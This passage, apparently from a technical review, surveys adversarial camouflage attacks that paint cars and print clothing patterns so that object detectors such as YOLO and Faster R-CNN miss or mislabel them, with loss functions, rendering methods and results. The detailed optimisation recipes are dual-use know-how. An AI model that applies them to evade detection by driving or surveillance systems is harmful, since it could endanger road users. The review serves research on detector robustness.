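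The attack alternates between two stages, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, sets out as an algorithm. Let $f_t(c)$ be the real score for camouflage $c$ in view $t$, which the attacker gets by running the simulator and the detector. Let $f'_t(c;\theta)$ be the clone's prediction, where $\theta$ stands for the clone's weights. The first stage fits the clone to the real scores:

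$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{c\in C,\,t\in T}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f'_t(c;\theta),\,f_t(c)\big)\Big]+\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_2$$

The average $\mathbb E$ runs over $C$, the set of camouflages tried so far, and $T$, a set of camera positions. The function $\mathcal L$ measures how far the prediction is from the real score, and the $\alpha$ term discourages large weights. The second stage keeps the clone fixed and looks for the camouflage with the lowest predicted scores:

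$$c'=\operatorname*{argmin}_{c}\;\mathbb E_{t\in T}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f'_t(c;\theta),\,0\big)\Big]$$

This is expectation over transformation, where the transformations are camera moves in the simulator. The attacker then paints the simulated car with $c'$, records the real scores, adds $c'$ to $C$ and repeats from the first stage. After a set number of rounds, the attack outputs the camouflage with the lowest real score.

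The alternation matters because an optimiser tends to find patterns on which the clone is wrong. Suppose the clone predicts a score of 0.1 for a new camouflage and the detector gives 0.7. Once that camouflage is in the training set, the next version of the clone should predict a score closer to 0.7, and the optimiser will try other patterns. A clone trained only once, on random patterns, would not be corrected in this way.

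Zhang and colleagues report that the camouflage hid the vehicle in many test cases and worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors, although according to the review it fooled other detectors only "to a certain extent". In one image, the detector labels the camouflaged car as a cake. Zhang and colleagues never put the pattern on a real vehicle, although the paper's full title mentions "physical vehicle camouflages" and detectors "in the wild".

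Hu and colleagues (2020), two of whom had worked on CAMOU, later criticised the clone network. The clone and the camouflage depend on each other, so optimising them together can converge on a poor solution. Simulators also add some randomness, so the same camouflage can get different scores in nominally the same view, and a clone that makes a single fixed prediction cannot represent this variation.

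Their alternative was an evolutionary search, which estimates the gradient by sampling. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$g\approx\frac{1}{\lambda\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}s(\zeta_k)\,(\zeta_k-c)$$

where $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_\lambda$ are random variations on the current camouflage $c$, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $s(\zeta_k)$ is the average score of each after rendering. Variations with high scores pull $g$ towards themselves, and the attack then moves $c$ the opposite way. The error shrinks with the square root of $\lambda$, so halving it takes four times as many variations, all of which the simulator has to render.

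They used this search instead to test whether painting one car could hide the other cars in the picture, and found that it barely did. At locations held back for testing, YOLOv3's average confidence in the unpainted cars was 57.1% when the central car had an ordinary colour, 54.1% when it had a random pattern and 53.3% when it had the optimised one. About four fifths of the drop therefore came from having a busy pattern, whether or not it was optimised. The experiment provides little evidence about how well the same search would hide the painted car itself.

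### Enlarge-and-Repeat in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, also built on Unreal Engine 4. It comes with maps and vehicle models, and users can change the surroundings, the camera and the car's paint with simple commands. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) describes an attack that paints the whole car except the windows and tyres, using neither the detector's weights nor a differentiable renderer.

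The paint image in this attack measures 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, which means more than 12 million colour values. That is far too many to choose by trial and error. The attack instead works on a small square pattern with sides of $2^p$ pixels and expands it to full size. The obvious way to do this is to stretch the pattern over the whole image. Enlarge-and-Repeat stretches it only part of the way and fills the remaining space with copies. If the small pattern $\tau$ has sides of $n$ pixels and each pixel grows into a block of $k$ by $k$, the colour at position $(u,v)$ of the paint image is

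$$X(u,v)=\tau\big(\lfloor u/k\rfloor \bmod n,\;\lfloor v/k\rfloor \bmod n\big)$$

For example, with $n=16$ and $k=16$, each copy is 256 pixels wide and the image holds 64 copies. The attacker then has only 768 colour values to choose.

Repeating a pattern also helps it work from different viewpoints. A camera sees only part of a car at once, so much of a single large pattern is always hidden, but most views include several complete copies of a small repeated one. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), repetition "somewhat weakens" the effect of changes in viewing angle. That seems about right, since it doesn't help with glare or very oblique views.

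A discrete search then picks the colours. Such a search generally changes some cells of the pattern, renders the car again, runs the detector and uses the new score to decide which version to keep. The resulting pattern looks like a mosaic. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the approach as effective, but that assessment applies to simulated cars and a fairly generous definition of success. The goal was to make the detector either mislabel the car or fail to draw a box with a high IoU, so a badly placed "car" box could count as a success.

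CARLA has since become a common test bed for vehicle attacks. Researchers can photograph different paint schemes from exactly the same positions, which is nearly impossible outdoors, and can take far more pictures. *ACTIVE* (2023), a later attack, used 14,400 rendered images to evaluate each texture and kept five car models out of the optimisation to test whether the pattern worked on unfamiliar shapes.

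### The cost of coarse, repeated patterns

The evidence is mixed on whether coarse patterns are weak and whether these attacks used them only because they had no gradients. CAMOU got its best result with a pattern of 16 by 16 cells, according to *DTA* (2022), which describes a later attack. Large cells presumably survive distance and blur better than small ones, and a clone network's task is easier with fewer inputs.

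For a comparison in CARLA, *DTA* rebuilt both CAMOU and Enlarge-and-Repeat at that resolution. The survey reports that DTA's own attack did better than previous work, both against the detector it was optimised for and against others. DTA also produces a repeated pattern, which *ACTIVE* groups with the other two as mosaic-like. The main difference is that DTA can calculate gradients through an approximation of the renderer, so the blind search probably weakened the early attacks more than the coarse cells did. This is only one comparison, though, and the developers of the winning attack ran it.

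Repetition presumably still makes the paint scheme less effective, because the bonnet and the doors have to carry the same pattern even if different colours would work better on each.

Neither attack included anything to make the pattern acceptable to people, and the survey describes the results of both as attention-grabbing. A car covered in coloured squares would draw attention in the street even if a detector missed it.

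### Universal Physical Camouflage

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, tried to make the pattern look like an ordinary picture. They also avoided the gradient problem by optimising without 3D rendering. They pasted flat patterns into 200 photographs of people, and cropped, resized and warped the patterns to imitate stretched cloth. Strictly speaking, this produces a set of adversarial patches rather than a texture. "Universal" means the same patterns should work on anyone.

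To control the pattern's appearance, the attacker chooses a natural image $I$, such as a photograph of a dog, and a limit $\epsilon$. After every update, the method moves any pixel that differs from $I$ by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. If a colour value in the photograph is 120 and $\epsilon$ is 30, the pattern's value must stay between 90 and 150. A small $\epsilon$ keeps the picture recognisable but leaves the attack fewer patterns to choose from. Huang and colleagues use example pictures to support their claim that the patterns look natural.

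The attack is white-box and targets both stages of Faster R-CNN. Its loss for the first stage, the region proposal network (RPN), is

$$L_{\text{rpn}}=\mathbb E_{i}\big[\mathcal L(s_i,y)+s_i\lVert d_i-\Delta d_i\rVert\big]$$

where $s_i$ is the confidence of proposal $i$, $y$ is the target score for background, $d_i$ holds the box's coordinates, and $\Delta d_i$ is a preset vector that shifts and distorts the box. The first term lowers the confidence. The second spoils the position of the box, and counts most for boxes that are still confident. After 100 rounds on this loss alone, the attack adds two more terms for the second stage. One promotes a wrong label and the other displaces the final boxes. A total-variation penalty applies throughout.

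Huang and colleagues tested the patterns in AttackScenes, a set of 20 virtual scenes with 18 cameras and three brightness levels, which gives 1,080 images for each set of patterns. They also stuck the patterns on volunteers and photographed them. The table shows the percentage of images in which a VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN still labelled the person correctly, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and no IoU requirement. The detector's default threshold is 0.8, and the lower one made the test harder for the attack. Labelling a person "dog" counts as a success for the attack, even though the detector still reports an object there.

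| Clothing | Virtual, standing | Virtual, sitting | Photographed, standing | Photographed, sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pattern | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Natural images | 96 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 adversarial patterns | 39 | 70 | 67 | 76 |
| 7 adversarial patterns | 37 | 74 | 59 | 54 |
| 8 adversarial patterns | 7 | 46 | 17 | 22 |

The natural images are a good control and show that covering clothes with pictures does almost nothing by itself. Huang and colleagues say that more patterns make the attack stronger, but in the virtual scenes, going from three patterns to seven made little difference, while adding an eighth made a large one. The choice of regions may matter more than their number.

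They also consider the virtual results a good guide to the real ones, which is true of the broad trend but not of the details. For people standing, the patterns worked less well in photographs than in simulation. For people sitting, the full set worked much better in photographs, where 22% of people were detected, compared with 46% in simulation. Each photographic figure appears to come from only 54 pictures, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

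In videos of volunteers walking towards the camera and changing posture, the detector labelled the person correctly in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. Darkness, motion blur, distance and oblique angles made the patterns less effective.

Huang and colleagues present the joint attack on both stages as a central idea, but imitating deformation helped much more. The detection rate for a standing virtual person was 7% with the full attack, 18% when only the classifier was attacked, and 66% without the warps. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' experience with T-shirts, although Huang and colleagues used generic warps rather than ones recorded from moving cloth.

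### Full-size cars and the problem of viewpoint

Universal Physical Camouflage was the only one of the three attacks tried on full-size cars. Huang and colleagues made new patterns to stop the detector from recognising cars and applied them to a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres uncovered. The detector recognised the plain cars every time, but it recognised the patterned cars in only 29 of 120 photographs (24%) and 120 of 453 video frames (26%). In some pictures it labelled the car as a bird.

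These are strong results for 2020, but the cameras stayed 8 to 12 metres away and within 45 degrees either side of a central view. That leaves out most of the positions from which a traffic camera or a drone might film a car.

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) tested Universal Physical Camouflage from more directions, using images of a simulated vehicle taken from eight compass directions, at distance settings from 5 to 20 and at camera pitches of up to 90 degrees. Universal Physical Camouflage was worse at evading detectors than the other attacks compared. The paper suggests that it did poorly in a digital test because Huang and colleagues had designed it for the physical world. The wider range of views and the use of detectors other than the one it was optimised against seem at least as likely as explanations. In Huang and colleagues' own virtual tests, patterns that cut the VGG-16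 detector's success on walking people to 4% left YOLOv3's at 69%.

For the comparison in *DTA*, the researchers allowed for the same weakness by painting the patterns on the bonnet, doors, roof and back of the car, so they had a fair chance of being in view. CAMOU and Enlarge-and-Repeat needed no adjustment because their patterns already covered every painted surface.

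## Differentiable renderers for painting a whole vehicle, 2021–2023

CAMOU and Enlarge-and-Repeat had to find their patterns without true gradients. From 2021, several teams used differentiable renderers to obtain these gradients. The first of these renderers drew cars much less realistically than a game engine does, and at least one texture optimised this way lost most of its effect in a better simulator. Researchers at Pusan National University in South Korea later tried to combine gradients with realistic lighting in two attacks.

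### How a renderer colours a pixel

A 3D car model is usually a mesh of small flat triangles. For each image pixel, the renderer finds the triangle closest to the camera, works out where on that triangle the pixel falls, looks up the texture colour there and adjusts it for the lighting. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020), in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, describe these steps for a fast renderer built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The position on the texture is a weighted average of three corner positions:

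$$A=u\,A_0+v\,A_1+(1-u-v)\,A_2$$

Here $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the UV map positions of the triangle's corners, and $u$ and $v$ describe how close the pixel is to the first two corners. At the middle of the triangle, all three weights are one third.

The result $A$ normally falls between the centres of four texture pixels, so the renderer blends them. If $A$ is a fraction $s$ of the way across and $t$ of the way down, the colour is

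$$c=(1-s)(1-t)\,\tau_{00}+s(1-t)\,\tau_{10}+(1-s)t\,\tau_{01}+st\,\tau_{11}$$

With $s=0.25$ and $t=0.4$, the weights are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10. If the four texture pixels have brightnesses of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the blend is 0.54. If this part of the car gets half the full light, the image pixel has a brightness of 0.27.

Now suppose that making this image pixel 0.01 brighter would raise the attacker's loss by 0.04, a gradient of 4. The gradient for each texture pixel is 4 × 0.5 times its weight. To lower the loss, the attack subtracts a tenth of that gradient from each of them:

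| Weight | Brightness before | Gradient | Brightness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.58 |

The image pixel darkens from 0.27 to about 0.24, and the loss falls by about 0.13. Each texture pixel usually contributes to several image pixels, and the renderer adds up the gradients from all of them. Paint on the far side of the car gets no gradient from that view, so the attack has to render the car from many directions.

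When the car is far away, one image pixel covers many texture pixels, and blending only four of them gives a more or less arbitrary colour. Good renderers therefore also keep smaller, averaged copies of the texture and use those at a distance. Laine and colleagues tested this by recovering a known texture from images taken at widely varying distances. Using the averaged copies raised the accuracy of the recovered texture from 25.6 to 32.9 decibels, which corresponds to about a fifth of the squared error.

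### Why gradients for shape are harder

A standard renderer gives each pixel the colour of the triangle that covers its centre. Moving a corner of the triangle slightly usually doesn't change which triangle that is, so the gradient of the pixel's colour with respect to the corner's position is zero. Where an edge crosses the pixel's centre, the colour jumps and there is no usable gradient.

Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, replaced the jump with a ramp when calculating gradients. If moving a corner 3 pixels to the right would bring the edge to a certain pixel and brighten that pixel from 0.2 to 0.8, the substitute gradient is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. The renderer uses this gradient only if the change would lower the loss. The rendered picture keeps its sharp edges. Laine and colleagues instead blended the colours of neighbouring pixels along the object's outline, so a small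 movement of an edge changes those colours slightly. Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri (2026), in *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing*, still list these jumps in visibility as a central challenge for differentiable rendering.

Someone who only wants to repaint a car can ignore the problem because the shape stays fixed. For any one view, the weights in the example above are then fixed too, and the image depends on the texture in a simple way. The problem does arise in *MeshAdv* (2018), which describes an attack on whole 3D objects using a version of Kato and colleagues' renderer.

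### The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) used the same renderer to optimise the paint on a car's entire body except the glass, tyres and lights. The renderer gives every triangle its own small texture, so there is no UV map to lay out. According to Perla and colleagues, such textures can show breaks where two triangles meet.

Each round of the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) starts from a CARLA picture of a car, taken from a known camera position. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel as car or background, produces a mask $m$. The renderer draws the newly painted car from the same position, and the attack pastes it over the old one:

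$$I_{\text{adv}}=m\cdot O+(1-m)\cdot I$$

where $O$ is the rendered car and $I$ is the CARLA picture. The attack then runs YOLOv3 on the result and lowers this loss:

$$L=0.05\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,b^*)+L_{\text{obj}}+0.5\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i+\sum_{j\sim k}(x_j-x_k)^2$$

YOLOv3 makes predictions at three scales. At scale $i$, $b_i$ is the predicted box and $p_i$ is the probability of the label "car". The true box is $b^*$, and $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness score. The last sum is the usual penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. Wang and colleagues compute it on the rendered picture rather than on the texture, so it also discourages visible breaks between triangles.

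FCA compared versions of its loss on detectors other than YOLOv3. Against YOLOv5, the paint succeeded 46% of the time with only the objectness and smoothness terms, 83% with the "car" probability in place of objectness, and 88% with the full loss. Thys and colleagues had found objectness the best target when hiding people from YOLOv2, but they tested on the same detector they had optimised against. One possible explanation for the difference is that a low objectness score transfers less well to other detectors. The smoothness penalty lowered FCA's success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points on any of the four detectors.

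The main test used 3,000 CARLA images. Wang and colleagues also printed the paint pattern on a laser printer, stuck it to a toy car and took 144 photographs from eight directions and three distances. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the car correctly at an IoU of 0.5. "Attention-based" is an earlier attack that covers only the roof, bonnet and doors. Wang and colleagues made the full-coverage version themselves.

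| Paint | YOLOv5, simulated | Faster R-CNN, simulated | YOLOv5, toy car | Faster R-CNN, toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92 | 86 | 100 | 89 |
| CAMOU | 74 | 70 | 72 | 44 |
| Attention-based | 73 | 62 | 100 | 65 |
| Attention-based, full coverage | 61 | 51 | 94 | 43 |
| FCA | 32 | 34 | 65 | 24 |

In simulation, extending the attention-based attack over the whole body lowered YOLOv5's detection rate by 12 points, and switching to FCA lowered it by another 28. The way Wang and colleagues optimised the paint therefore helped more than the extra coverage. YOLOv5 still detected the toy car with FCA paint in about two thirds of photographs. Wang and colleagues did not test a random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the drop any busy paint would have caused.

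They also tested distance, using rendered cars on a plain background. The success rate against YOLOv5 was nearly always 100% at the closest distances, fell to between 69% and 92% at 10 units, and rose back to almost 100% at 20. The recovery is probably an artefact, because the success rate counts only cars that the detector found before the repainting, and it found few at long range. For example, one group of 90 images at 15 units has a success rate of 80.85%, which is possible only if the detector originally found the car in 47 of them and the attack succeeded in 38 of those.

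FCA's renderer, from Kato and colleagues, omits most of the effects of light on a real car. It multiplies each triangle's colour by a single factor, the sum of ambient light and a directional light that is strongest on surfaces facing it. It doesn't model cast shadows or reflections, and it doesn't average the texture when the car is far away. The background street comes from CARLA, but the renderer doesn't use that street's lighting on the car.

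### Coated Adversarial Camouflage

Most attacks on vehicle detectors are content with any error. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors*, wanted Faster R-CNN to label a vehicle as a person from every side. Their attack, Coated Adversarial Camouflage (CAC), runs the detector's first stage, keeps the 300 highest-ranked region proposals, and then pushes the second stage towards "person" in all of them at once:

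$$\min_{c}\;\mathbb E_{e}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P\big(\text{person}\mid R(c,e),p_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the texture, $e$ is a random set of viewing conditions, $R$ is the renderer and $p_i$ is one of the $n=300$ proposals. *ShapeShifter* had also frozen the proposals when attacking flat stop signs. Duan and colleagues argue that using many proposals helps the attack transfer. The proposals frame the vehicle in slightly different ways, some cutting off part of it, so a texture that works in all of them is less likely to exploit a quirk of one framing. In their tests, the attack transferred better as they raised $n$ from 50 to 300.

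CAC's simulated conditions are simpler than FCA's. The vehicle can have any rotation, but the background is a single flat colour, and there are no cast shadows or reflections in the paint. To simulate changes in lighting, the attack scales the picture's brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2, then adds or subtracts a small constant. It also varies the strength of each colour channel by up to 30% to allow for printing errors, and adds noise.

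Duan and colleagues tested the texture on a jeep in a city they built in Unity, a different game engine. They took 400 pictures of each paint scheme from all around and above the jeep, half in bright light and half in dim. A label of either "car" or "truck" counted as correct. The figures are average precision (AP) out of 100, and only the first detector is white-box.

| Detector | Plain | Random pattern | CAMOU | CAC | CAC, side views only |
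|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 | 100 | 91 | 55 | 6 | 8 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 97 | 85 | 52 | 14 | 22 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 98 | 91 | 69 | 53 | 85 |
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 80 | 28 | 23 | 29 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 | 89 | 64 | 49 | 67 |

The random pattern did little, so CAC's effect comes almost entirely from the optimisation. Transfer varied considerably, even among versions of Faster R-CNN that differ mainly in the network that extracts image features. The comparison on YOLOv3 favours CAMOU, because Duan and colleagues had optimised CAMOU against that detector.

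From the side, the ResNet-101 version still had an AP of 85. Duan and colleagues left the wheels unpainted, and the wheels stood out when they mapped which parts of the picture supported the label "jeep". This plausibly explains why the attack was weak from the side, and the same explanation applies to any attack that covers only the bodywork.

They also 3D-printed the vehicle in the adversarial colours and filmed it on a turntable. The white-box detector rarely found the vehicle up close but did better as the camera moved away, probably because the pattern was less clear in the footage. So a texture optimised on flat backgrounds can work on a real object. The published results for the printed vehicle are a chart and example pictures, with no other paint scheme for comparison.

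### A network that recolours the simulator's car

*DTA* describes the Differentiable Transformation Attack, the first of the two Pusan attacks. Its developers kept CARLA's realistic pictures and trained a network to predict how each picture would change if the car were painted differently.

The training pictures show a Toyota Camry at 75 spots in a CARLA town, photographed from eight directions at each spot, with every shot repeated in 50 flat colours. The network is given a picture of the car in one colour, along with a second colour, and is trained to reproduce CARLA's picture of the car in the second colour. Because the colours are flat, the training pictures contain no pattern that could end up in the wrong place.

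The network never processes the new paint directly. It converts the reference picture into four correction images and then combines these with the paint by subtraction, addition and multiplication. For the second attack, the team found that two correction images were enough:

$$x=M\odot\eta+F$$

where $\eta$ is the new paint as it would appear from this viewpoint without any lighting, $M$ and $F$ are the correction images, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On a shaded door, $M$ might be 0.4 and $F$ 0.05, so paint with a brightness of 0.9 would appear as 0.41. On a tyre or a window, $M$ should be close to 0, and $F$ supplies the original pixel. A bright reflection would also mean a small $M$ and a large $F$, because the paint underneath hardly affects what the camera records. The gradient with respect to the paint is simply $M$, so the attack doesn't waste effort on paint that glare will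 hide. Athalye and colleagues' turtle relied on an expression of the same form, but they calculated it from a simple lighting model, whereas here a network learns it from a simulator.

The attack then optimises a pattern of 16 by 16 cells to minimise

$$-\log\big(1-\max C\big)$$

averaged over the training views, where $\max C$ is the highest "car" confidence in the picture. The loss is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.1, and its slope is steepest when the detector is most confident.

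The attack's weak point is how it estimates where each cell of the pattern will appear. It treats the pattern as a flat, endlessly repeating sheet, then shifts, scales and tilts it to match the camera's angle. This is roughly right for a door but wrong for a curved bonnet. Random extra shifts, scalings and rotations make the pattern less sensitive to the error but don't remove it. The network's accuracy on new pictures doesn't measure this error, because those tests used solid colours too.

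The evaluation used images of the painted Camry at 200 places in four other CARLA towns, taken from 5 to 15 metres away. Against EfficientDet-D0, a compact one-stage detector, the attack lowered AP from 98 to 34, while a random mosaic lowered it to 62 and Enlarge-and-Repeat to 46. Against YOLOv4, the attack lowered AP only to 76, almost the same as the 77 for Enlarge-and-Repeat. Having gradients barely helped there, which suggests that 16 by 16 repeated cells may leave little room for improvement against a stronger detector.

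The team also 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3 cars at one-tenth scale, one plain and one with the pattern made for EfficientDet-D0, and photographed each from eight directions at ten places. EfficientDet-D0's AP fell from 94 on the plain car to 34 on the patterned one, and YOLOv4's fell from 96 to 61.

### Triplanar mapping

The second Pusan attack, *ACTIVE*, fixes the placement problem with triplanar mapping, a standard way of texturing terrain in computer graphics. The method projects the same square pattern onto the car from three directions (front to back, side to side and top to bottom) and, at each point, uses the projection that meets the surface closest to head-on. This requires only the point's position and the direction the surface faces there.

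*ACTIVE* sets out the calculation. The simulator provides a depth image, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface at every pixel. From this and the camera's settings, the attack computes each point's 3D coordinates $(x,y,z)$. Two short lines along the surface, to neighbouring points, give the surface normal $n$, the direction at right angles to the surface. The attack then finds the largest component of $n$, ignoring its sign, drops that coordinate, and uses the other two to look up the colour:

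$$\eta_p=\begin{cases}\eta(y \bmod w,\; z \bmod w) & \text{if } |n_x| \text{ is largest}\\ \eta(x \bmod w,\; z \bmod w) & \text{if } |n_y| \text{ is largest}\\ \eta(x \bmod w,\; y \bmod w) & \text{if } |n_z| \text{ is largest}\end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is the width of one copy of the pattern, and "mod" gives the remainder after dividing by $w$, which makes the pattern repeat.

For example, a point on the roof might be at $x=1.3$, $y=0.7$ and $z=1.5$ metres, with a normal of about $(0.1, 0.05, 0.99)$ and copies of the pattern half a metre wide. The normal's third component is the largest, so the attack drops $z$. Dividing $x$ and $y$ by 0.5 leaves remainders of 0.3 and 0.2, which puts the point 60% of the way across the pattern and 40% of the way down. In a pattern of 64 by 64 pixels, counting from zero, that is column 38 and row 25.

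A UV map is specific to one car model. The same texture pixel might be on the bonnet of one car and the rear door of another, so a texture optimised for the first would be scrambled on the second. With triplanar mapping, a patch of the pattern has the same colours and scale, and nearly the same shape, on any car's roof, so the attack can optimise one pattern on several cars at once. The Pusan team used five, from a small Citroën to a large Nissan off-roader.

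On a sloping surface, the projection stretches the pattern by a factor of $1/|n_k|$, where $n_k$ is the largest component of the normal. This factor is about 1.4 at 45 degrees and at most $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7. The pattern also breaks where the largest component changes, such as between the roof and the side, because a different projection takes over there. During optimisation, the attack shifts the pattern by up to half a copy and rescales it by up to 25%, so its effect shouldn't depend on where each copy begins.

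*ACTIVE* pairs this mapping with the simplified recolouring network, which learned from nine colours: black, white, grey and the six strongest primary and secondary colours. The simplified network matched the original's accuracy with 82% less training data. That makes sense because the network only has to find a straight line for each pixel and colour channel, and two points are enough to determine one.

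### Lowering the score of every class

*DTA*'s loss covers only the "car" score. If the detector relabels the car as a cake with a confidence of 0.8, the loss is close to zero even though the detector still reports an object. *ACTIVE*'s "stealth loss" considers every box that overlaps the car by an IoU of more than 0.5. It multiplies each box's objectness by its highest score for any class, then applies the same logarithm as *DTA* to the largest result. With an objectness of 1, the cake box would have a loss of 1.6, which the optimisation would continue to reduce.

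The full objective adds two penalties, each with a weight of 0.25. The first penalises differences between neighbouring texture pixels. The second penalises texture colours that are far from all the dominant colours of the background images, using the formula of the non-printability score with those colours in place of printable ones. The resulting pattern looks somewhat like graffiti, and *ACTIVE* describes it as still abstract.

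### The same textures in a realistic simulator

The Pusan team loaded the finished textures into Unreal Engine, the game engine behind CARLA, to test how much each optimisation had depended on its own renderer. The table shows YOLOv3's AP for an Audi e-tron. The last column comes from a separate test with more varied camera positions. "Ordinary camouflage" is an unoptimised camouflage print.

| Paint | In the attack's own renderer | In Unreal Engine | In Unreal Engine, more views |
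|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 99.6 | 90.7 |
| Random pattern | – | – | 70.0 |
| Ordinary camouflage | – | – | 60.3 |
| CAMOU | – | – | 59.2 |
| FCA | 52.1 | 92.3 | 76.9 |
| DTA | 16.9 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
| ACTIVE | 1.3 | 7.3 | 19.5 |

FCA lost most of its effect and did worse than a random pattern. The Pusan team attributes this to reflections on the metallic paint, which covered the texture and which FCA's renderer doesn't model. The comparison is unfair to FCA in one respect, because paper stuck on a toy car, or a matt wrap on a real one, would presumably reflect less than metallic paint. But it shows that a texture that scores well in a simple renderer can be nearly useless in a better one. DTA's loss of 25 points is at least partly due to imprecise placement, since its network does account for reflections.

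The ordinary camouflage did almost as well as CAMOU against YOLOv3 and better against SSD (another one-stage detector) and Faster R-CNN. Simulation tests that compare an attack only with plain paint can therefore make the attack look much stronger than it is.

On five cars that the team had kept out of the optimisation, ACTIVE's AP was 22.6, close to its result on the Audi. DTA also did no worse on unfamiliar cars, with an AP of 32.2, although the team had optimised it on the Audi alone. Repeating a small pattern may be enough to make it work on different cars. Triplanar mapping seems instead to make the pattern stronger, because the optimisation runs on accurate pictures.

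The team also tested the attack with parts removed. With *DTA*'s loss and simple projection, the AP was 60.5. Adding triplanar mapping lowered it to 48.2, adding random changes in brightness, contrast and size instead lowered it to 48.4, and adding both lowered it to 24.7. These gains are probably exaggerated, because the starting version was much weaker than the real DTA in the table above.

Switching to the stealth loss lowered the AP only slightly, to 22.5. But AP for the "car" class is a poor measure of that loss's effect, because a car mislabelled as a cake lowers it as much as a car the detector misses. The smoothness penalty lowered the AP a little more, to 20.2. Using both appearance penalties raised it to 28.2, so matching the background colours weakened the attack.

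For some of the detectors attacked, the choice of detector to optimise against mattered more than any of these losses. Optimising the pattern against the newer YOLOv7 instead of YOLOv3 lowered the AP of Sparse R-CNN, a detector used in neither optimisation, from 42.0 to 18.0. When optimised against YOLOv3, ACTIVE had beaten DTA on Sparse R-CNN by less than two points.

For a physical test, the team again made two one-tenth-scale Teslas, one plain and one patterned, and took 240 photographs of each, in five places and from eight directions. YOLOv3's AP fell from 90.8 on the plain car to 8.8 on the patterned one, and YOLOv7's fell from 95.0 to 48.8. The team printed the pattern that worked best against YOLOv3, so the result doesn't show how well the better-blended patterns work. As in the *DTA* test, the plain car was the only comparison.

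## Repeating textures that work on any piece of cloth, 2022

The strongest vehicle attacks relied on an accurate 3D model of a rigid car. Clothes bend and fold, and in 2022 Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing thought 3D rendering could not yet imitate this well enough. Their AdvTexture, made without a 3D model, is a flat, repeating pattern optimised so that a piece cut from anywhere in the cloth should fool the detector. A tailor can make the cloth into any garment without lining up the pattern.

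### The segment-missing problem

A camera in front of a printed T-shirt records the whole patch, but one beside the wearer records only a distorted strip, which may have little effect because the attacker optimised the patch as a whole. Hu and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem.

Covering the garment with copies of the patch keeps some of the pattern in view from every side, but the visible area rarely lines up with a single copy. If that area is the size of one copy but is shifted half a copy to the right and half a copy down, it contains one quarter from each of four copies, all in the wrong corners, so the colours are all present but not in the arrangement that the attacker optimised.

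Hu and colleagues measured the effect by digitally pasting patterns into 288 photographs containing pedestrians. The patch from Thys and colleagues, pasted whole, cut YOLOv2's AP from 1.000 to 0.352. When they tiled the same patch and pasted random crops of the result, the AP was 0.827, so misalignment removed nearly three quarters of that drop. The T-shirt pattern from Xu and colleagues was weaker when pasted whole, with an AP of 0.744, which rose to 0.844 with random crops of the tiled pattern. A repeating pattern of random colours gave 0.963.

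### Stage one: a generator that treats every position alike

The first stage trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into patterns. Its input, called the latent, is a grid of 9 by 9 cells, each holding 128 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Its output is a pattern of 324 by 324 pixels.

All seven layers of the generator are convolutional, so each applies the same small filters at every position. Away from the edges, two parts of the input grid that hold the same numbers therefore produce the same pattern. The numbers are random and follow the same distribution everywhere in the grid, so crops of a given size also follow the same distribution wherever they come from in the texture. Once the generator has learned to make effective crops in a small pattern, the attacker can feed it a larger grid and get a texture for a larger piece of cloth without further training.

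Hu and colleagues' proof covers ordinary convolutions, which don't enlarge their input. The generator's output has about 36 pixels for each cell of the grid, so strictly speaking the result should hold only for shifts by whole cells.

Training also needs a definition of a good crop. Hu and colleagues give each crop $\tilde\tau$ an energy $U$, which is low when the crop works well, and convert it into a probability:

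$$p_{\text{adv}}(\tilde\tau)=\frac{e^{-U(\tilde\tau)}}{Z},\qquad U(\tilde\tau)=\frac{1}{\beta}\big(U_{\text{obj}}+\alpha\,U_{\text{TV}}\big)$$

$U_{\text{obj}}$ is the average confidence of the detector's boxes after the attack pastes the crop onto people, with the usual random changes and TPS warps. $U_{\text{TV}}$ is the usual total-variation penalty, $\alpha$ is its weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller the constant $\beta$, the more the distribution concentrates on the best crops. Suppose the expression in brackets is 0.2 for one crop and 0.5 for another. With $\beta=0.1$, their energies are 2 and 5, so the first crop is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the second. With $\beta=1$, it is 1.35 times as probable.

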